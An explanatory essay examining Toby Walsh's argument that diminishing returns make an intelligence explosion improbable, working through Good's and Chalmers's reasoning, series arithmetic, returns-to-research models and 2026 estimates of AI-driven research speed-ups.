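# Toby Walsh's diminishing-returns argument against an intelligence explosion

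## The intelligence explosion and what Walsh denies

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far past the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that such an explosion is improbable. One of his reasons was that an AI that keeps improving itself may gain less each time, so that its intelligence never passes some finite level, though that level might still be above the human one.

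### Good's reasoning and Chalmers's version of it

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

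Walsh ends his quotation there, but Good's sentence continues. As *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) points out, Good adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This condition concerns how people would fare afterwards and does not change the reasoning about design.

That reasoning has a small gap, because a machine that can design better machines than people can may not be able to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closed the gap in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best they could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for each machine after it. The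 argument doesn't establish how much more intelligent each new machine will be, which leaves room for Walsh's point about diminishing returns.

Chalmers then set out the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every premise, to allow for a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

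Chalmers bases the step from AI to AI+ on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that its builders can easily improve. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not qualify, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. He thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably would qualify.

Good's explosion occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. Chalmers counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. He supposes that each system creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. Each move from a system to its successor is a generation, and the increase in intelligence is the gain. This process is called recursive self-improvement, whether a system rewrites itself or builds a replacement. Chalmers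 concludes that if every generation gains at least δ, the sequence will eventually reach AI++.

Chalmers saw that any number of steps of size δ could fall short of AI++ if the distance were too large. He suggested ruling this out by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. Intelligence then grows like compound interest. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a system that starts at the human level passes the hundredfold mark at the 49th generation.

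Compound interest needs a steady rate, though, and Chalmers's argument gets it from the assumption he considered most crucial, the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He argued that it only has to hold for one class of systems whose members can keep producing members of the same class, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++, perhaps a hundred.

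Chalmers also listed ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish so that each gain leads to a smaller one in the next generation, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Six years later Walsh argued for all three, but the only passage of Chalmers he quotes comes from the earlier step, about improving the method that produced the first AI.

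### Exponential growth, and on what scale

Walsh prefers the term "technological singularity". He traces the idea to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, and credits the science fiction author Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with making it popular. People have used the word for anything from fast technological change to a literal infinity, so Walsh defines it as the point at which we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and at which its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. A machine that improves itself meets this definition only if its improvements compound quickly.

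He follows the definition with two "mathematical quibbles", and both turn out to matter.

Exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The function 2^t, where t is time, doubles with every unit of time, reaching 2 at t = 1, 4 at t = 2 and 1,024 at t = 10, but its value is finite at every moment. The function 1/(1−t), an example of what mathematicians call hyperbolic growth, does have a singularity. It starts at 1 when t = 0 and reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, where the function has no value. The two functions differ in how strongly the quantity feeds back on its own growth. The slope of 2^t is proportional to its height, whereas the slope of 1/(1−t) is the square of its height.

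Walsh remarks that many proponents of a singularity argue only for the exponential kind. Some have argued for faster growth. Chalmers cites a 1996 calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which artificial researchers double computing speed after two years of work. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also notes that physics would stop the speedup well short of infinity.

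In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord finds this sort of growth harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest, because the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If designing and building a successor always takes at least a week, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and growth never becomes infinite. Ord stresses that growth can still be faster than any exponential while remaining finite at every date, as with 2 raised to the power t², and that this intermediate class has been neglected. Walsh's definition requires only exponential growth, the slowest of these kinds, so his denial is a bold one that rules out the faster kinds as well.

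His other quibble is that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A measure that grows as 2^t is exponential, but its logarithm grows linearly, so the same machine can show either kind of growth. Chess ratings, for example, are roughly logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a program that gains a hundred rating points every year improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Mathematics alone can't settle which of these is its "intelligence" at chess.

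Chalmers had likewise conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Neither he nor Walsh specifies which scale to use. Chalmers asks for a measure that fits our intuitions well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its ordinary meaning. Walsh asks for an "appropriate and reasonable scale" and simply assumes that intelligence is a real property that we can measure and compare.

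This difficulty also applies to Walsh's argument. Suppose a system's accuracy on some test goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% over successive generations. Its gains in percentage points are shrinking, and its accuracy is nearing a plateau, a finite level that it can approach but never pass. But each generation also makes a tenth as many errors as the last, and that rate of improvement shows no sign of slowing. Anyone who claims that gains are shrinking, or that they are exploding, therefore has to specify a scale and explain why that scale is the one that matters.

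### What Walsh accepts and what he denies

Walsh rejects the idea of an exponential runaway in machine intelligence, but he still expects AI to become superhuman. In 2016 he thought this would happen in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, and said that many of his colleagues agreed.

Walsh rejects the idea of a singularity more firmly in some places than in others. He promises strong arguments against the "possibility" of one, then calls it "improbable", and in the conclusion says only that we "might never" see one. "Improbable" is the fairest reading, since he uses it when carefully defining his position.

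Walsh calls his arguments the "fast thinking dog" (speed alone is not intelligence), the "anthropocentric" argument (human-level intelligence is not a special threshold), "meta-intelligence" (being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it), "diminishing returns", "limits of intelligence" (nature may limit how intelligent anything can be) and "computational complexity" (even exponential improvement is not enough to solve some problems).

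Walsh defines the singularity by exponential growth, so he and Chalmers could both turn out to be right. Suppose machine intelligence rose by the same amount every year on some agreed scale. This linear growth would not be a singularity in Walsh's sense, but it would eventually pass every level, including AI++. If the yearly increase were large enough, it could reach AI++ within the decades that Chalmers allows. Only a plateau below AI++ would refute Chalmers outright. Walsh sketches a tamer future, in which we might get superhuman machines but have to program much of them "painfully ourselves". In that case, the effect on the economy and society may be less dramatic than either the optimists or the pessimists expect. He still wanted people to start planning for AI's effects on work and war.

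### The paper's history and Walsh's later views

Walsh presented the paper in February 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society, part of the AAAI-16 conference in Phoenix, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv the same month. *AI Magazine* printed it in 2017. For that version, Walsh added an abstract with a looser definition, in which the singularity is a tipping point into runaway "technological growth". He also dropped a line about people using only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. He left the forecast and the passage on diminishing returns unchanged.

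He returned to the subject in his book *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018). In an extract published by Scroll.in, he says computers that match humans are at least half a century away, and perhaps a century or more. This is later than his 2016 forecast, even though that forecast was for computers that exceed humans. It also fits poorly with the book's title, since half a century from 2018 is 2068. His dates are best taken as rough. His aim had also changed, since the book disputes that the singularity is inevitable, which is much easier than showing it to be improbable.

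Walsh says in the paper that most of the debate about the singularity had taken place outside mainstream AI, and in the book he finds it telling that proponents were usually futurists or philosophers. That observation is now out of date. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

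Walsh does not seem to have returned to the diminishing-returns argument in 2025 or 2026, though he has had plenty of occasions to. In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, Walsh (2025) describes Good's explosion without objecting to it. He calls it conceited to think that computers which match our intelligence would not go on to surpass it, and he welcomes the "imminent arrival" of smarter AI. His reasons for not worrying much about superintelligence do not depend on the machine's progress slowing down. He says that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, and that the world already contains collective intelligences, such as large companies, which competition and regulation keep in check.

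In February 2026 Walsh gave a speech at Australia's National Press Club titled "AI: doom or boom?". UNSW Sydney's *'Dangerously unprepared'* (2026) reports that he spoke about scam advertising, chatbots and suicide, weak regulation and low public investment. It does not mention machines that improve themselves. His book *God AI* followed in September. In a review for The Point (2026), Bill Browne writes that Walsh gives several reasons why superintelligence might be out of reach but expects smarter-than-human AI anyway, probably within this lifetime. Browne does not say whether diminishing returns is one of those reasons.

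Walsh gave an interview that summer at an AI conference in Bremen, published in August as Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*. He said that AI helps him prove theories, and that scientists who don't use it will be unable to compete because others will work much faster and reach deeper insights. If that holds for AI researchers too, AI is already speeding up the work of improving AI. Walsh's 2016 argument is consistent with this as long as improvements get harder to find at least as fast as the researchers speed up.

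## Gains that shrink with each generation

Walsh makes the diminishing-returns argument in a single paragraph and leaves part of it unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion requires each generation to be better than the last by a constant fraction.
2. AI systems have so far improved easily at first and then only with great difficulty.
3. Systems that improve themselves will follow the same pattern.
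4. Infinitely many gains can have a finite sum, if they shrink fast enough.

Walsh concludes that a system's total improvement "could be bounded" even if it improves itself forever. He never says that self-improving systems will show the same diminishing returns as ordinary AI systems, but without that assumption the record of ordinary systems would have no bearing on them. His only other comment on that record is that the early, easy progress helps explain why AI's pioneers were so overoptimistic.

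Walsh gives an example in which improvement continues forever but stays bounded, and one example is enough to show that this is possible. He also argues more broadly that a singularity is improbable, which arithmetic can't establish. That claim depends on AI's record so far and on whether machines that design machines will repeat it.

### How high the plateau would be

In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and he says the system will never more than double its intelligence. Suppose it starts at 1 and the first gain is d. The gains are then d, d/2, d/4 and so on, which add up to 2d, so intelligence approaches 1 + 2d. That is a doubling only if d is 0.5, when the system goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. If the first generation already doubles the system's intelligence, d is 1 and the limit is 3. If the gains are percentages that compound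 (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), the limit is about 2.38. Walsh's error doesn't undermine his point, because intelligence plateaus in every case.

The ratio between one gain and the next matters far more than the size of the first gain. If a system starts at 1, first gains d, and then gains r times the previous amount at each step, its limit is 1 + d/(1 − r), which grows very large as r gets close to 1. The table shows where the system ends up if its first gain is 0.1, or 10%. In the middle column the gains are fixed amounts, and in the right-hand column they are percentages of the current level.

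| Each gain as a share of the last | Limit if gains add | Limit if gains compound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.65 |
| 0.99 | 11 | about 17,000 |

The last figure is so large because gains that start at 10% and shrink by only a hundredth each time stay fairly close to 10% for dozens of generations. A system with steady gains of 10% passes Chalmers's hundredfold mark for superintelligence in the 49th generation, and one whose gains shrink by a hundredth each time passes it in the 65th. Superintelligence can therefore arrive only sixteen generations later than with steady gains, even if returns diminish in every generation and the total is bounded.

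Walsh chose the ratio of one half as an illustration and does not base it on any measurement. A plateau might lie just above the human level or thousands of times higher, and these would be very different futures. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author make a related point in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent critics. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

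Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, shows why the ratio matters with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.99. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then settled at a new plateau. Then k reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the example shows that a series of ever-higher plateaus does not guarantee that the next step will end in one.

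Yudkowsky expects an explosion, but he also describes how one could fail to happen, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". An AI might, for example, get back only the logarithm of the work w it puts into improving itself. If w is 100, the return is about 4.61, and reinvesting that raises the return to only 4.65. Each gain is about a hundredth of the one before, so improvement nearly stops after the first round.

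### Chalmers's fixed step

Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the ways his thesis might fail. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The top row of the table shows this case, in which intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. He called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an explosion. By "structural" he meant that the obstacle comes from the nature of intelligence and design, rather than from a disaster or a decision to stop.

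In a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott called its argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers pointed out in his reply that his definitions rule out such a series, because they require every gain to be at least the fixed amount δ.

This is a good answer to the charge that the argument is invalid, but a definition can't keep real gains from shrinking. If they fall below δ, the sequence ends. The dispute is then about whether steps of at least δ would continue, which depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepts this. He says that his whole case may depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles in the symposium focused on it.

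Chalmers's own defence of it is short. He thinks a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to so many breakthroughs that the next gain would be well over 10%. As evidence, he says that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Skeptics of an explosion can agree that returns were high then. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers. It isn't obvious that the gap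 in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. This last point is the most damaging, because the proportionality thesis concerns a chain of designers, and Turing's computer was not a designer.

Chalmers also considers the worry that a system which improves by small steps might get stuck, like a climber at the top of a low hill who can go no higher without first going down. He thinks this is unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that some path upwards will usually be open. Designers can also spot a promising kind of design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". This is a reasonable answer to the worry, but it doesn't show how large the gains will be, since a system could keep leaping to higher hills forever while gaining less height each time.

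In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than anyone alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts this because a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. He allows that designing AI may be different. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't guarantee steady gains without facts about how AI design works.

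### Shrinking gains with no plateau

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of Walsh's six arguments. He had made much the same arguments in 2015, including that diminishing returns set in quickly once a system has found the easy improvements. He replies that many quantities grow by less and less and still grow without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... Its third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The sum therefore eventually passes any number, even though the terms keep shrinking.

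Shrinking gains do not have to lead to a plateau, but growth can still be far too slow to be an explosion. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 0.5 in its first generation, 0.5/2 in its second, 0.5/3 in its third, and so on. It doubles its intelligence by the fourth generation but takes about 37 million generations to reach ten times its starting level. At one generation a day, that is about 100,000 years.

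The result is less hopeless if the gains are percentages that compound, so that the system improves by 50%, then 25%, then about 17%. The system reaches ten times its starting level in the 78th generation, but reaching a hundred times its starting level takes more than 7,800 generations. The level rises roughly with the square root of the number of generations, so the total number of generations must roughly quadruple for the level to double.

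The harmonic series also makes it harder to draw conclusions from AI's record. Suppose the gain in generation n is 0.5 divided by n to the power 1.1, instead of by n. After ten generations this system is at 2.34, and the harmonic one is at 2.46. With any noise in the measurements, the two would be hard to tell apart, even though this system levels off at about 6.3 while the harmonic one never does. Even a long record of shrinking gains might not show whether there is a plateau ahead, let alone where it is.

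Yampolskiy adds that an improving system might also find better improvements, and concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. He gives no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely. His mechanism is a version of the proportionality thesis, so it needs the same support.

### When generations get shorter

The arithmetic so far counts gains per generation, but an explosion depends on gains per year. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, so that infinitely many fit into two years. A system whose gains followed the harmonic series would pass every level of intelligence within that time, as would one that gained a flat 0.1 in each generation, even though 0.1 is a shrinking fraction of what it already has. Walsh's first premise, that an explosion requires each generation to be better by a constant fraction,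 therefore holds only if generations all take about the same time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten generations of steady 10% gains take 1,023 years and raise intelligence only 2.6 times.

This combines the speed explosion from Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation with shrinking gains. If no generation can take less than a week, 37 million generations would take at least 700,000 years, while the 65 generations that brought a hundredfold increase in the earlier example could take as little as fifteen months. With that limit, shorter generations can make up for returns that diminish slowly, but not for returns that diminish as fast as the terms of the harmonic series.

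If intelligence truly plateaus, more speed only brings the system to the plateau sooner. Chalmers argues that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In 2012 he imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. He thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He stipulates that an increase in speed is not an increase in intelligence, so such a being could exist even if intelligence plateaus.

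### Shrinking on one scale, steady on another

Walsh's claim that AI systems have shown diminishing returns also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose four successive systems get 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of the steps in a task wrong. Each system makes half as many errors as the one before, but accuracy rises by 4 points, then 2, then 1, which is Walsh's halving series with its plateau at 100%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how such improvements affect performance on long tasks. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. The longest task it completes at least half the time therefore has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. For the four systems above, this is about 8, 17, 34 and 69 steps, so the task length roughly doubles each time even though the gain in accuracy halves.

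The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how language models behave in practice by giving them a list of words, each paired with a number, and then one word per turn. The models had to look up each number and keep a running total, so the task required almost no knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

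Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes once the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. The simple formula therefore overestimates how well these models do. But larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

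Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from the record. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He invites critics of these measures to propose others that show consistent exponential growth, and says he had seen no plausible ones. Task length is now a reasonable candidate. It may also be more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since designing a better AI is a long task in which an uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. But task length keeps growing only as long as error rates keep falling. If errors levelled off at 0.5% per step, task length would plateau at about 138 steps, according to the formula.

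### A record set by human designers

Even if progress in AI has shown diminishing returns, people produced that progress. Walsh says so in another of his arguments, where he notes that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every improvement came from researchers' hard work. He offers this as evidence against a singularity, but it also means that in 2016 there was almost no record of self-improvement from which to predict how it would go.

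Much of the pattern he describes also occurs within a single method. A machine learning algorithm often stops improving on a task, however much it is tuned. Researchers may then switch to a different method, as they did when deep learning overtook older approaches to speech recognition and computer vision. Each method can level off while the field keeps improving. Chalmers relies on this in his answer to McDermott. He doesn't expect any single method to lead all the way to superintelligence, but expects more intelligent systems to keep finding better ones.

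Yudkowsky gives a more general reason not to extend the record to self-improving systems. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against relying on a past pattern to predict the effects of a new policy. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to technology. Every advance in recorded history has come from human brains that stayed essentially the same, so the record shows how fast such brains make progress. He argues that researchers who could use their discoveries to make themselves faster or more intelligent should progress faster.

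He reworks his 1996 calculation to show how much this could matter. If the first doubling takes 18 months, computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He does not believe those numbers, but he thinks progress would be substantially faster than before.

Thorstad replies that diminishing returns are "a feature of problems, not agents", so changing the researchers does not remove them. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper, whoever is fishing. He seems right that a more intelligent researcher would also use up the easy discoveries first. But a more intelligent researcher can also make more of the hard discoveries, and in Good's scenario the researchers keep getting more intelligent. So whether the gains shrink depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of finding the next improvement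 or the systems' ability to find it.

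## Problems that get harder, and measured returns to AI research

Walsh's second argument for diminishing returns applies even if AI systems are easy to improve. He says they might get exponentially better and still stall if the problems they must solve to become more intelligent get harder even faster. For example, researchers who double their abilities every year will still slow down if each year's discoveries take three times as much work as the previous year's.

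### The complexity brake

Walsh takes this idea from *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were answering Kurzweil, who had forecast a singularity around 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because people would also have to write the software, and would first need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They said this understanding gets harder to extend as it deepens, an effect they called the complexity brake. In the passage Walsh quotes, they say that studying natural systems in more depth typically requires "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories. Walsh adds only that some people think theoretical physics is also running into a complexity brake.

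Kurzweil replied that month in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design is much simpler than its wiring. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every connection separately, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly. His example was a planning problem that computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

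Kurzweil was right that building AI didn't require a full account of the brain, though not for the reason he gave. Researchers built today's AI by training neural networks on very large amounts of data, without first understanding how human cognition works. But machine learning research could also have a complexity brake, which would be enough for Walsh's argument. Kurzweil's planning example doesn't rule this out, because it shows how much the algorithms improved, not how much more work each improvement took than the last.

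### Effort against difficulty

A model from the economics of growth puts both quantities in one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays the same. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and software improves at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

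where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how far extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings progress twice as fast, and if researchers get in each other's way, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, since every doubling of A makes the next one 2^β times as hard. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

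Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. The table shows growth over ten doublings if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | How much harder ideas are after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.81 times | 128 times | 4.7 years |
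| 1 | 1 | the same | 1,024 times | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.23 times | 8,192 times | 30 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but ten doublings also multiply research effort by 1,024. In the top row, difficulty rises only 128-fold, so progress ends up eight times as fast as it began, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 years. In the bottom row, difficulty rises faster than effort, so progress ends up eight times slower, and ten more doublings would take another 240 years. Walsh could therefore be wrong about the explosion even if he is entirely right that AI research has diminishing returns.

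In this model, if r is below 1, growth is not exponential, so there is no singularity as Walsh defines it, but software still improves without limit. No fixed value of β produces a plateau like the one in his halving series, because difficulty rises by the same factor with each doubling. A plateau would require difficulty to approach infinity at some finite level. Evidence of a low r would therefore support his claim that there will be no runaway, but it would not establish his separate claim that total improvement is bounded.

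Proponents of an explosion had asked much the same question. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on returns on "cognitive reinvestment" draws on human evolution. Natural selection did not become more intelligent, yet it produced human brains from those of our ape-like ancestors in a few million years, with no sign that returns were falling sharply. He took this as a reason to expect good returns for a system that does become more intelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates the rate at which a system's intelligence grows by dividing "optimization power", the skilled effort put into improving it, by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system itself supplies most of the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially. Walsh's second route amounts to saying that recalcitrance will rise faster than optimization power.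 Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had measurements of AI research that could settle whether it will.

### Estimates of r

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the fullest sceptical case. Besides rising difficulty, he points to physical limits and to bottlenecks, which can hold back a whole system however fast its other parts improve. His best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which examined Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

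This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it is an awkward example for a sceptic about an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips went through more than 21 doublings over that period, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio of the two, r, is therefore about 5. If transistors could have done the engineers' work, Moore's law would have sped up enormously.

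Transistor counts overstate progress, since a chip with twice as many transistors is rarely twice as useful. For the productivity of the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about a third. Whether r is above or below 1 depends on the field and the measure, so AI software needs its own estimate.

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, did this in 2024 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented, and got an r of about 0.8. For AI software in general, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). The range reflects their judgment as well as the data, and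 it covers both the explosion and the slowdown in the table. The data are also hard to interpret because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so nobody can easily tell how much the researchers would have achieved without the extra computers.

### Two measurements from 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies for outsiders to look for its effects directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed attempt in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount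 and AI use.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

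This greatly surprised forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect an intelligence explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates it into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

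Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough at coding to have caused that. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers had been training models for.

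If nostalgebraist is right, a single new training method caused the speed-up, and the pace is weak evidence of what happens when AI improves AI. METR had reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, but it states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

OpenAI's figures concern an earlier stage of the work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word or fragment that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities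 over the whole text, so a lower figure means better predictions.

METR researchers analysed results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards. Under ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, improvements should keep getting smaller.

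The sharp bend looks like the opposite of diminishing returns, but the slow progress in the years before it matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and scaled up again. That would produce a sharp bend without any help from AI.

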